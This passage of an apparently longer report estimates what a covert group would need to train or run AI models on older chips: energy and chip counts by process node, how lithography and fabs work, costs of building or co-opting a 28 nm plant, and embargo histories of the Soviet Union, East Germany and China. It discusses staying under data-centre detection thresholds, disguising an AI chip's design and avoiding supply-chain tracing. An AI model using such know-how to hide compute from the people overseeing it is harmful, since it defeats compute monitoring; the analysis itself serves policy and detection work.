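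The first two gains are easiest to see in energy use. On a 45 nm chip, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 0.2 picojoules. Fetching an instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules, however much arithmetic the instruction does. If it does a single 16-bit multiplication and addition, which take 1.5 picojoules, nearly all the energy goes to fetching. If it multiplies whole blocks of numbers, fetching adds only about a quarter to the energy used for arithmetic. A designer could use both lower-precision numbers and block operations on an old node.

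Still, Dally's figure of 2.5 understates what a project would lose by going back to 28 nm. Nvidia had room for so many block-multiplying circuits because transistors had shrunk. At the P100's density, an H100's 80 billion transistors would cover 3,200 square millimetres, about four times the area of the largest chip a lithography machine can print.

Measurements of energy use suggest a moderate penalty for going back one step in process technology. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) cites an experiment in which training BERT took 146 kilowatt-hours on four A100s and 368 on four RTX 8000s, which are 12 nm Nvidia graphics cards. The RTX 8000s used 2.5 times as much electricity, though part of the difference came from their design and slower memory.

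### A 10²⁵ FLOP run on old and new chips

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 800 H100s a year at 40 percent utilisation. The same formula gives about 6,300 V100s:

*10²⁵ ÷ (1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 6,300*

Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 11.3 kilowatts, and its V100 server draws up to 3.5. The table adds 30 percent to these figures for cooling and other equipment. It is based on four H100 servers or ten V100 servers per rack, and three square metres of floor per rack, including aisles.

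| For a one-year run | V100 (12 nm) | H100 (4 nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6,300 | 800 |
| Servers | 790 | 100 |
| Power | 3.6 MW | 1.5 MW |
| Electricity used | 32 GWh | 13 GWh |
| Racks | 79 | 25 |
| Floor space | 240 m² | 75 m² |

The older chips need about two and a half times as much electricity and three times as much floor space, but neither would prevent the run. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $1.9 million, and 240 square metres of floor space is about the size of a tennis court. Both sites would also need rooms for cooling and electrical equipment.

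The number of chips is a bigger problem. If each V100 interrupted training as often as each H100 did when Llama 3 was trained, the project would be interrupted about every eight hours, compared with every two and a half days with 800 H100s. It would also have to connect eight times as many chips. Forty percent utilisation would be ambitious for V100s, and at 20 percent the project would need 12,600.

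OpenAI trained the large language model GPT-3 on V100s in 2020. That run took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the run in this example.

### Memory may be the limit

A processor can calculate only as fast as its data arrives. Dividing peak speed by memory bandwidth gives the number of operations a chip must do on each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. This number is about 140 for the V100 and about 300 for the H100. Training can reach it because the chip uses each piece of data many times. Generating a single answer takes only about one operation for each byte of the model's weights, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

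Reading from memory also uses a lot of energy, and a smaller node barely reduces it. In Dally's figures for 45 nm, fetching a 32-bit number from external memory takes 640 picojoules, about 170 times as much as multiplying it. *Exstill* (2026), a proposal for a chip that generates text efficiently, reports that arithmetic used 2.1 to 4.3 times less energy on a newer node than at 45 nm, while reading conventional external memory took the same energy on both. HBM reduced the energy needed by placing the memory closer to the processor, not by shrinking the transistors.

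Old chips with HBM are better at running models than their peak speeds suggest. An H100 has 7.9 times the arithmetic speed of a V100, which is a 12 nm chip, but only 3.7 times its memory bandwidth. For work limited by memory bandwidth, 3.7 V100s could replace one H100 and would draw about 1.6 times as much power. A project that only wanted to run an existing model would therefore lose less by using 12 nm chips than one that wanted to train its own.

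Without HBM, the penalty could be far worse. A model with 7 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 7 gigabytes, which would just fit in the first TPU's 8 gigabytes of ordinary memory. At 34 gigabytes a second, the TPU could read the whole model about five times a second and so produce at most about five tokens a second for one user, while an H100 could produce nearly 500. Google's engineers estimated in 2017 that giving the TPU the memory of a graphics card of the time would have tripled its speed on the same process node.

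Graphics memory may be the project's best substitute for HBM. The RTX 4090 gaming card uses it to reach a memory bandwidth of about 1,000 gigabytes a second, slightly more than a V100's, without advanced packaging. But each card has little of it, and most graphics memory comes from the same three companies that make HBM. If the adversary controlled those companies, the project would have to take memory from old gaming cards.

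Another option is to keep the whole model in memory on the processors themselves. The American company Groq has sold a 14 nm chip that does this, with no external memory. Each chip holds about 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each would need at least 300 of them.

Spreading a model over many chips makes the links between them more important. On one of Dally's slides, a single copy of GPT-4's parameters takes up 20 chips. If those are H100s with 80 gigabytes each, the same copy would need 50 V100s with 32 gigabytes each, and training would need more because working data also takes up memory. *Defying Moore* left these links out of its main comparison, citing a finding that perfect communication would improve performance by 10 to 40 percent. The performance loss could be greater for thousands of slow chips connected with improvised equipment.

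### Which nodes are still usable?

The table estimates what it would take to match the 16-bit arithmetic performance of 1,000 H100s, which would be enough for a project that adapts an existing model for a narrow purpose. The first three rows use the rated power of Nvidia's eight-chip servers plus 30 percent. The last two rows are extrapolations.

| Node | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nm (H100) | 1,000 | 1.8 MW |
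| 7 nm (A100) | 3,200 | 3.3 MW |
| 12 nm (V100) | 7,900 | 4.5 MW |
| 28 nm | 16,000–20,000 | 9–18 MW |
| 65 nm | 85,000 or more | Probably over 50 MW |

Nvidia's best 28 nm chips had about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the V100, so the project would need at least twice as many chips of the same size. The power range assumes that each operation takes two to four times as much energy as on a V100. A better design than the V100's could improve these figures, and a lack of HBM would worsen them.

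At 7 nm, the penalty is mainly cost. Huawei's Ascend 910B, which Chinese plants make at about 7 nm, had a third of the H100's performance at a third of the price, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. At 12 to 16 nm, the project would need far more chips and several times the power, but it could still do useful work if it had fast memory. With enough money, it could match 10,000 H100s using about 79,000 chips and 45 megawatts.

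At 28 nm, matching 1,000 H100s might be possible, but matching 10,000 would take at least 160,000 chips and 90 to 180 megawatts, which is too much for a secret group. Nodes of 65 nm and older are impractical even for the smaller target. At 90 nm, the transistors of a single H100 would cover about 57,000 square millimetres, most of a standard wafer. Chips that old could still do small jobs, such as checking the results of faster chips that the project didn't trust.

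The extra power also makes a site easier to find. A site could hold about 5,400 H100s before it reached 10 megawatts, the size above which Clymer's program recognised every data centre. With V100s, it would reach 10 megawatts at the equivalent of about 2,200 H100s, and with 28 nm chips at between 550 and 1,100. The project could divide the chips among smaller sites, but slow connections between buildings would slow it down more if it used old chips, because it would have more of them to link.

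## What would it take to build a chip plant from scratch in secret?

A 28 nm chip is just about good enough for a small covert cluster, but if no existing plant would make it, the project would have to build its own plant. Most of the science is in textbooks, so the hard part is getting hundreds of machines and materials to work together without alerting the companies that supply them.

### The steps and what they use

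*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) reports that a single chip often takes more than 1,000 production steps. Most steps repeat one cycle. One machine adds a film to the wafer, a second prints a pattern on it, and a third carves the pattern into the film. Cleaning and polishing then prepare the surface for the next layer. According to ASML, a chip can take 100 or more rounds of printing. A 28 nm chip takes roughly 40 to 50.

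| Step | What happens | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer | A furnace forms a cylinder of silicon, and saws cut it into discs | Very pure silicon, crystal furnaces, polishing machines |
| Deposition | A thin film of insulator, metal or silicon forms on the wafer | Vacuum chambers, pure gases such as silane |
| Lithography | Light shines through a mask (a plate carrying the pattern) onto photoresist, a light-sensitive coating | Lithography machine, photoresist, one mask for each pattern |
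| Etching | Plasma or acid removes the material that the photoresist leaves bare | Fluorine and chlorine gases, acids, ultrapure water |
| Doping | A machine fires boron, phosphorus or arsenic atoms into the silicon to set how it conducts | Ion implanters, furnaces, highly toxic gases |
| Metal layers | About ten layers of copper wiring connect the transistors | Plating baths, polishing pads and slurry |
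| Testing | Fine needles touch each chip's contacts and check that it works | Test machines, a set of needles built for that design |
| Packaging | Saws separate the chips, and machines mount them on a wired base | Bonding machines, circuit substrates, solder |

Design software turns a circuit into the patterns for the masks. To do this accurately, it needs measurements of how transistors behave when made at the plant that will produce the chip. A new plant has no such measurements, so the project would have to make and test many wafers before it could finish the chip's design.

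The air also has to be extremely clean, because one speck of dust can ruin a chip. Many other things can go wrong too. If each of 1,000 steps left 99.9 percent of the chips undamaged, only 37 percent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) would survive them all. At 99.99 percent per step, 90 percent would survive. A new plant therefore needs inspection machines to find which steps are causing the losses.

Khan and colleagues estimate that in 2019, companies based in the United States, Japan and Europe had 96 percent of the market for chipmaking machines, and Chinese companies had 1 percent.

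### What an EUV machine does

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print depends on its light and its optics:

*smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and *k₁* describes how well the plant has tuned its process. It can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. With *k₁* at 0.3, the three main types of machine compare as follows:

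| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 nm | 0.93 | 62 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |

The tightest wiring has a half-pitch of about 90 nm on a typical 65 nm chip, about 45 nm on a 28 nm chip, and about 20 nm on a 7 nm chip.

No ordinary lamp or laser gives off enough EUV light, so the machine makes it from tin. According to ASML, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin at 70 metres a second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one vaporises it into a plasma at about 500,000 kelvin, which emits the light. The lasers have to hit all 50,000 droplets that pass each second, only 1.4 millimetres apart.

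Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a near-vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, each with more than 100 layers a few nanometres thick. If one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be 0.1 millimetres high, according to TrendForce. Fragments of the exploding tin would soon spoil the first mirror, so a flow of gas carries them away. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* reports that the mirror usually lasts well over a year.

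Knowing all this doesn't help much in building an EUV machine. The German company TRUMPF makes the laser, and says the finished machine weighs 180 tonnes and has 3,000 cables. Shipping one takes 40 freight containers. Zeiss makes the optics in a subsidiary that works only with ASML, and ASML's contracts forbid its main suppliers to sell EUV parts to anyone else, as Low and colleagues describe.

China's secret EUV project shows how far a much stronger group has got. More than 3,000 researchers, including former ASML employees, reportedly work on it, according to James. In early 2025 they finished a prototype that fills nearly a whole factory floor, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. By August 2026 the prototype had produced light but no chips.

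The power of the light source is one of the remaining problems. ASML's production light sources deliver about 600 watts. A Chinese university group has reached about 100 watts, and the source Langdao Silex unveiled in October gives 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). With the same optics and photoresist, a 15-watt source would take forty times as long as ASML's to expose a wafer. Particle accelerators can also produce EUV light, but the one Tsinghua University has proposed needs a ring 100 to 150 metres around, which would be hard to hide.

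The Chinese project didn't stay secret either. Its engineers worked under false names in a guarded compound, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*, but Reuters found out within a year of the prototype's completion.

### Lithography at 65 nm and 28 nm

A 65 nm plant can use dry DUV machines, which chipmakers have been buying since around 2000. For 28 nm, the project would need an immersion machine, which uses the same light but has a layer of water between the last lens and the wafer to raise the numerical aperture. Repeated exposures can print finer patterns, but each one needs another mask and must align with the previous one to within a few nanometres.

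Dry lithography machines are easier to get, but the 65 nm chips they make are too slow and power-hungry to match even 1,000 H100s.

Older machines are still very hard to build. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, the optics have dozens of components, each of which must sit within a nanometre of its correct position. The Chinese state-backed company SMEE was founded in 2002 and had a prototype dry machine for 90 nm in 2011. Low and colleagues say it has never achieved commercial sales, while James says it was in mass production by May 2025. Ahn Jin-ho, a lithography specialist at Hanyang University, told Jo that he had not yet heard of anyone using a Chinese machine of this type in mass production. Even by James's account, SMEE needed more than twenty years to reach a level ASML had reached by the early 2000s.

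A newer Chinese immersion machine can reportedly print 28 nm chips. But a 2026 Straits Times report, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*, quotes JP Morgan analysts who warned that building a handful of machines doesn't show they can run reliably through thousands of wafers.

The project would therefore have to buy a used machine. Brokers and refurbishers trade in old DUV machines, and some Chinese fabs already keep theirs running with independent engineers and grey-market parts, according to James. But an adversary that controlled ASML would know where nearly every immersion machine was delivered, because ASML made most of them. Nikon made most of the rest. Dry machines are older, more numerous and more widely scattered, so they would be harder to trace.

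### What real plants cost

Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a typical fab as having 1,200 tools, each worth millions of dollars, and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment. Building one costs about $10 billion and takes 6,000 construction workers three to five years. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest describes larger fabs, with 2,000 tools in a clean room of 40,000 square metres. Each tool needs about fifty connections for utilities such as gas, water and power.

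Recent projects by experienced companies give an idea of the time needed:

| Plant | Process | Cost | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona (first fab) | 4 nm | Part of a $40 billion plan for two fabs | Construction from 2021, production from late 2024 |
| Rapidus, Japan | 2 nm | About 5 trillion yen ($32 billion) planned | Construction from September 2023, pilot line from April 2025, mass production planned for 2027 |
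| TSMC's joint venture in Kumamoto, Japan | 12 to 28 nm | $8.6 billion | Construction from April 2022, production from December 2024 |

In 2023, AMTS still listed TSMC's Arizona site as a $40 billion project, but by March 2025 TSMC was planning to spend $165 billion there on six fabs, packaging plants and a research centre. Rapidus is a new company, but it isn't a precedent for starting from nothing, because it had billions of dollars from the Japanese government, a process developed with IBM, and an EUV machine from ASML.

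Fabs are built faster in places with more experience building them. In Taiwan, a fab takes about 19 months from permits and design to handover, according to Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*. Semiconductor Digest gives comparable figures of 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe. Exyte, which builds fabs, says that equipment accounts for over 80 percent of their cost, so a cheap building in a secluded place would save the project little money.

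TSMC's Kumamoto plant is the most useful comparison because it makes 28 nm chips. TSMC planned it for 55,000 wafers a month, at about $156 million per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. A plant that made only 1,000 wafers a month would cost more than that, because it would still need at least one of nearly every kind of machine, and most would be idle much of the time. Such a plant might plausibly cost a few hundred million dollars with used equipment, or over a billion with new equipment, but these are guesses.

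Staff would also need time to learn. According to *The Silicon Leash*, by the blogger dnhkng, TSMC's American recruits for Arizona needed 12 to 18 months of hands-on training from experienced staff in Taiwan. A covert project might recruit a few veterans, but it couldn't send its staff to a working plant to learn. Since TSMC needed more than two and a half years to get its Kumamoto plant running, five years would be fast for a secret group.

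### Home-made chips and desktop plants

A person can make a simple chip at home. Sam Zeloof built a lab in his parents' garage in New Jersey, mostly from second-hand equipment, and made a six-transistor chip in 2018 while still at school. In 2021 he made one with 100 transistors. He shone the patterns from a modified video projector through a microscope instead of buying masks. The smallest features were about 10 micrometres wide, similar to those in Intel's first processor, released in 1971.

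Zeloof showed that one person can learn and carry out all the main steps of making a chip. But a circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers takes around 2,000 transistors, so one multiplier would require twenty of his chips, and Google's first TPU has 65,536 multipliers.

Japan's Minimal Fab is a more serious attempt to shrink the chip plant. Its developers, led by the national research institute AIST, build machines about 30 centimetres wide that each handle one wafer at a time. The wafers travel between machines in sealed capsules, so the plant doesn't need a clean room, and a project could hide it in an ordinary office. AIST aimed for a complete line costing about 500 million yen, or a few million dollars.

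Minimal Fab's wafers are only 12.5 millimetres across, with an area of about 123 square millimetres, while a single TPU chip covers 331. The features it makes are also around a micrometre or larger, so a TPU's circuit would need more than a thousand times its usual area. Minimal Fab suits sensors and other simple chips that customers want in small numbers.

Nanoimprint prints much finer detail with a simpler machine. It presses a patterned stamp into liquid resist and hardens the resist with ultraviolet light. It needs no EUV source or complicated lenses. In 2023, Canon launched a commercial machine that prints 14 nm lines, far finer than 28 nm chips require, and it delivered one to a research institute in Texas the next year.

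Nanoimprint lithography is difficult because the stamp touches the wafer. A trapped particle can damage the stamp, which then repeats the flaw on every chip it prints. An optical machine shrinks its mask's pattern, flaws included, to a quarter of the size, but a stamp prints its flaws at full size. Each layer also has to line up with the one below. Memory makers have shown the most interest, partly because memory chips have spare cells that can replace faulty ones. A small group could probably print one good layer this way, but a working processor needs dozens. The adversary could also easily watch who buys Canon's nanoimprint machines.

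### Writing with electrons

A focused beam of electrons can draw patterns finer than any DUV machine can print, without a mask. Universities around the world have such machines. The drawback is speed, because the beam draws the pattern point by point. The time for one layer is

*time = dose × area ÷ current*

The dose is the electric charge that the resist needs per square centimetre. Take a dose of 30 microcoulombs, a beam of 10 nanoamperes, and a 300 mm wafer with half its surface to expose. The wafer's area is 707 square centimetres, so the beam has to cover 353. That gives

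*(30 × 10⁻⁶ × 353) ÷ (10 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 1.06 million seconds*

or about 12 days. If 30 layers needed this treatment, one wafer would take a year. The project could print the coarser layers with an old optical machine and write only the ten finest with the beam, but a wafer would still take four months. These figures leave out the time to move and align the wafer.

A higher current would help, but electrons repel one another, so a stronger beam is harder to keep narrow. Multi-beam machines avoid this problem by using many weak beams at once. The Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication makes one with 262,144 beams and a total current of up to about 1 microampere, a hundred times the current in the example. At that current, a layer takes about three hours. A plant that wrote 30 layers on each of 100 wafers a month would need twelve such machines running continuously.

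IMS's machines write masks, not wafers, so the project would have to adapt them. They also cost tens of millions of dollars each, and only IMS and one Japanese company, NuFlare, sell many of them. The Dutch company Mapper tried to build a multi-beam machine for wafers, with about 65,000 beams. Its goal was one wafer an hour, while ASML's best immersion machines expose 330. Mapper went bankrupt in 2018, and ASML bought its technology.

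CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* concludes that electron beams are suited to masks and prototypes but not to high-volume production. Making masks in-house could still be valuable, because an outside mask shop would see the whole design. A full-size mask pattern for an optical machine covers about 137 square centimetres. With the same dose, beam and half coverage, one mask takes 2.4 days, and a set of 45 takes about three and a half months. An old immersion machine could then use the masks to pattern thousands of wafers.

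### What a small plant could produce

Suppose the project had a 28 nm plant that made 1,000 wafers a month. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 175 chips the size of Google's first TPU. If half of them work, the plant makes 87,500 good chips a month. Each can do 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, against nearly 2,000 trillion for an H100:

*87,500 × 92 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 4,070 H100-equivalents a month*

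At that rate, the project would need about eleven weeks to make the 10,000 accelerators required to train its own model. That is surprisingly fast for a process the industry introduced in 2011, but the estimate is misleading in several ways.

The first TPU can't train a model, and a 28 nm training chip would need larger circuits for 16-bit arithmetic. At 28 nm, it takes 16,000 to 20,000 chips the size of an Nvidia V100 to match 1,000 H100s in training. The plant's working chips have the total area of about 35,500 V100s, so its monthly output falls to the equivalent of roughly 2,000 H100s. That assumes the project keeps the chips small, because larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. At the defect rate that spoils half of the TPU-sized chips, only about 18 percent of V100-sized chips would work, which cuts the output to the equivalent of about 600 H100s a month.

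Memory is just as serious a limit for running finished models. Together, the 87,500 TPUs can read from memory only as fast as about 900 H100s. Each TPU would also need 8 gigabytes of memory, or 700,000 gigabytes in total, and the project couldn't make the memory chips on the same production line. It would also have to connect tens of thousands of slow chips with boards, cables and switches.

Electricity would soon limit the project too. At the TPU's rated power, each month's output would draw 6.6 megawatts before cooling, so a year's output would need almost 80 megawatts. A covert project would therefore have no use for a plant this large, unless the aim were to finish quickly and shut it down. A plant with a tenth of the output, 100 wafers a month, would produce nearly 5,000 H100-equivalents in a year measured by rated computing speed, or around 1,000 measured by memory speed. That would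 be enough to adapt an existing model and run it.

The main obstacle would be building a 28 nm plant, not getting enough output from it. A plant a tenth of the size wouldn't be ten times easier to build, because it would need nearly as many kinds of machines, chemicals and skills. This fits Koopmanschap and Barten's view that even once secret fabs become feasible, they will be easier to find than the computing sites they supply.

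### Using a plant that already exists

Old chip plants are sold fairly often. In 2019 the American chipmaker onsemi agreed to buy a 300 mm fab in New York State from GlobalFoundries for $430 million, along with a licence for its 65 nm and 45 nm processes. In October 2021 Texas Instruments paid Micron $900 million for a fab in Utah. These prices are a small fraction of what a new plant costs, and the sites came with power, water, permits and trained staff. But Texas Instruments, which has made chips since the 1950s, still needed 14 months to start production in Utah, even though the building was finished.

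Buying a plant would attract attention from regulators, suppliers and the press. The project would do better with willing help from people who already ran a 28 nm plant. A plant that makes 40,000 wafers a month for car and appliance makers could set aside 1,000 for the project, or 2.5 percent of its output. It would already have the machines and a reason to buy every chemical it needed. Several companies besides TSMC run 28 nm lines, and an adversary that concentrated on the newest plants might not control all of them.

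The supplies that give a project away differ between the two routes:

| Supply | New secret plant | Existing plant |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machine and spare parts | Very exposed, since few companies make or service them | Ordinary orders |
| Photoresist | Exposed, since few companies make it and it spoils | Ordinary orders |
| Toxic and flammable gases | Exposed, since they need permits and special transport | Ordinary orders |
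| Wafers | Small enough to buy through brokers | Ordinary orders, if somebody adjusts the counts |
| Masks | Exposed, unless the project writes its own | Exposed, unless the project writes its own |
| Memory and packaging | Exposed in large quantities | Exposed in large quantities |
| Electricity and water | Similar to other medium-sized factories | No visible change |

Photoresist is probably the hardest of these for a new plant to secure. It usually keeps for only six to twelve months, even refrigerated, so the project couldn't stockpile ten years' supply before a takeover. It is also hard to make, and Japanese companies dominate production. Low and colleagues report that, despite years of state support, Chinese producers have less than 1 percent of the market for the types used in DUV machines. Wafers are easier to get unnoticed, because the world's fabs use millions a month and a thousand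 more would hardly show in the totals.

At an existing plant, the main thing to hide would be the chip's design. A quarter of the first TPU is one large block of identical multipliers, so an engineer who saw the layout could easily recognise it as an AI chip. The project would have to keep the design from most of the plant's staff or pass it off as a chip for other arithmetic-heavy work, such as image processing. An adversary that required every plant to submit its mask files would probably still identify the chip.

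Construction would also make the plant harder to hide, because the workers would know they were building a clean room even if they didn't know what it was for. Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs* cites a Deloitte estimate that a new fab needs 6,000 to 8,000 workers. A small plant might need several hundred.

### Could AI shorten the work?

AI could help most with the parts of the job done on a computer. In 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented QiMeng, a system that designs processors automatically, and compared one of its designs to a phone processor core that Arm introduced in 2012. Low and colleagues think coding agents could already speed up work on lithography, because EUV machines run on millions of lines of code. They expect better simulations and automated labs to help later. But they say much of the work will still depend on physical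 experiments, and they consider the size of AI's effect one of the largest uncertainties in their forecast.

A 2023 experiment gives a rough idea of how this might go. Lam Research, which makes etching machines, had engineers and computer algorithms compete to find the right settings for etching a deep, narrow hole in a simulated process. The best engineer needed $105,000 worth of simulated tests. The algorithms on their own nearly always did worse, because they wasted tests on hopeless settings. When an engineer did the early work and an algorithm took over for the fine-tuning, the cost fell by about half. Today's AI models can draw on far more information about chipmaking than those algorithms could, so they might be able to do part of the engineer's work too, but the experiment covered only one of the hundreds of steps in making a chip.

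Physical delays are harder to shorten. A wafer takes two to three months to go through a complete 28 nm process. If a new plant needed ten rounds of complete test wafers, each based on the results of the last, those rounds alone would take about two years. Engineers can test a few steps separately in days. A good AI might learn more from each wafer and need fewer rounds, but it couldn't make a furnace or an ion implanter run much faster.

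China's experience in 2026 suggests that parts can be the bottleneck even when expertise and money are not. According to James, late deliveries of imported Japanese components limited production of the new immersion machine to about five that year. Better AI might help a company design its own replacements, but somebody would still have to manufacture and test them.

AI might help a covert project most by letting it recruit fewer specialists, since anyone the project approaches might report it. A model saved from before the takeover could explain procedures to less experienced staff and help them diagnose faults from inspection images. It would help least with tacit knowledge, much of which the plant's staff would have to rediscover on their own machines.

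## How have countries cut off from chip technology fared?

The Soviet Union, East Germany and China have all tried to build chip industries while their rivals withheld the best technology. All three made working chips but stayed years behind. They had far more money and people than a covert project would.

### The Soviet Union's copied chips

In January 1950 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, to agree on which strategic goods to keep from communist countries. It had 15 members by the early 1980s, including Japan and West Germany, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982).

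Soviet engineers got around the embargo mainly by copying Western chips. A US government report, which senior CIA official Robert Gates sent to outside readers, traced most Soviet chips to a Western original (Gates, 1985, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*). For example, the Soviet KR580IK80A was a modified version of Intel's 8080A processor, and its makers worked Intel's part number into its name.

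An engineer can copy a chip's layout by photographing its layers and tracing the connections, but the photographs don't show how the plant made the chip. The economist Joseph Berliner pointed this out in 1976, according to *Constructing Socialism* (Stokes, 2000), a history of East German technology based on the state's archives.

The Soviets therefore needed Western machines too. According to the report Gates circulated, they acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. Traders falsified licences and set up dummy companies, often with help from Soviet intelligence. Under a separate programme with a budget of about half a billion roubles a year, 12 defence industries submitted requests for Western documents and single items of hardware. Soviet collectors at least partly filled about a third of these requests each year.

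The equipment helped the Soviets narrow the gap. The report estimated that the West led in microelectronics by ten to twelve years in the mid-1970s and by only four to six years in 1985. But it predicted that the gap would widen again, because newer chips had hundreds of thousands of connections to trace and needed more complicated processing. The US government published the report to win support for tighter controls, so it had a motive to emphasise Soviet gains.

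The Soviet lag had causes besides the embargo. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* blamed disputes between ministries, poor customer support, and officials' fear that people would use computers against the state. Soviet chipmakers also had few customers. Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* notes that the plants at Zelenograd, the closed city at the centre of the industry, sold mainly to the military, while American companies could sell to the whole non-communist world. Zelenograd's plants shut down after the Soviet military dissolved in 1992.

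### East Germany's megabit chip

In 1977 East Germany's leaders learned that their country was up to nine years behind in microelectronics, according to *On the way to world class*, an article for Berlin's DDR Museum (Marotz, 2014). The lag threatened the country's exports because Western buyers increasingly wanted machines with modern electronics.

The government responded with a programme that was very large for a country of about 17 million people. According to Stokes, it spent about 20 billion East German marks on microelectronics research and development between 1981 and 1988. By 1988, the three main state-owned groups, Carl Zeiss, Robotron and Mikroelektronik, employed about 21,000 research staff.

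East German marks were of little use abroad, so the state also set aside scarce Western currency. In 1979 the electronics ministry received 48 million hard-currency marks for imports from the West. Another 60 million went to trade officials to buy equipment that the embargo made hard to get. The Stasi, the secret police, helped obtain it.

The most useful supplier was the Japanese company Toshiba, which could charge high prices for embargoed goods. In March 1981 the head of Mikroelektronik asked Toshiba to let three of his specialists study its memory production and to sell him an American exposure machine, and he politely threatened to end their business relationship. Toshiba's president agreed to most of his requests but wanted four weeks to think about the machine. By early 1982, under American pressure, Toshiba was warning that it could not cooperate as before.

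In February 1986 East Germany's top leadership, the Politburo, ordered the development of a one-megabit memory chip, which could store about 35 typewritten pages. The state budgeted 2.2 billion marks for research on this and other advanced chips between 1987 and 1990, and 6.4 billion for plants and equipment. Zeiss and Elektromat Dresden built some of the chipmaking machines themselves, including electron-beam writers and ion etchers, according to the German weekly Jungle World.

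Even so, the megabit project lacked half the equipment it needed for pilot production and 30 percent of the staff, according to a report from early 1988 that Stokes found in the archives. At the end of 1987, the country still couldn't make 64-kilobit chips, which have a sixteenth of a megabit chip's capacity, in steady volume with an acceptable yield.

When Zeiss presented the megabit chip to the East German leader, Erich Honecker, on 12 September 1988, it may have used a substitute. The Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum, a computer museum, reports in its catalogue entry *Speicherbaustein U61000C* that staff swapped the original for a similar chip shortly before the ceremony. Stokes suspects that the sample Honecker later took to Moscow came from the West.

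The programme produced working chips, but Marotz says the research centre in Dresden made only small quantities, at about 100 times the cost of the equivalent Western chip. Toshiba had been mass-producing its version for two years and was already developing a four-megabit chip.

Full production depended partly on a missing machine, a high-voltage ion implanter. East German agents bought one in the United States and sent it to a military site in Argentina, to be sent on through Morocco. In January 1989 the Stasi reported that the transport plane had not received permission to take off. A month later it reported that Leybold, an important West German supplier, was under growing pressure from its parent company, Degussa, and that Leybold's managing board had been required to confirm in writing that it would not break the embargo.

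Stokes thinks East Germany chose the wrong goal by trying to catch up with countries that had far more engineers and capital. It could have concentrated on less advanced components and used them throughout its industry. Each new generation of chips also took more work to develop. Intel's first microprocessor took nine person-months in 1971, while a 32-bit model ten years later took 100 person-years.

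Espionage seems to have been more worthwhile for the East German economy as a whole. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, compared the flow of information from East German informants with productivity in each industry. They estimate that, without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality pieces of information, and it was largest in industries already close to the West German level. Stolen documents would therefore probably help experienced chipmakers much more than beginners.

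### China's 7 nm chips

China has had far better access to foreign equipment than the Soviet bloc did. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, but Chinese plants could still buy many of the older DUV machines. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses these for its 7 nm chips.

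SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The process TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million, according to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's AI chips. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor confirmed that N+3 is denser than SMIC's earlier processes, but found that it is still much less energy-efficient than foreign ones.

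SMIC does not publish its yields. As an illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of Huawei's phone chips work. Those chips cover 137 square millimetres, and a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are equally likely everywhere, the yield of an 800-square-millimetre chip, about the size of an H100, would be

*0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 12 percent*

This probably explains why Huawei's latest AI chip, the Ascend 950, uses smaller pieces of silicon than its predecessor, the 910C. The 950 joins two pieces of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C joined two of about 665. By the same formula, 35 percent of the smaller pieces would work, compared with 18 percent of the larger ones.

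At 35 percent, a wafer would yield about 50 good pieces. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would take about 42,000 wafers, or 3,500 a month. This figure is rough because it depends on the assumed 70 percent. SMIC also has to make phone chips and serve Huawei's competitors. According to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026), SMIC's limited capacity is a more immediate problem for China than chip design.

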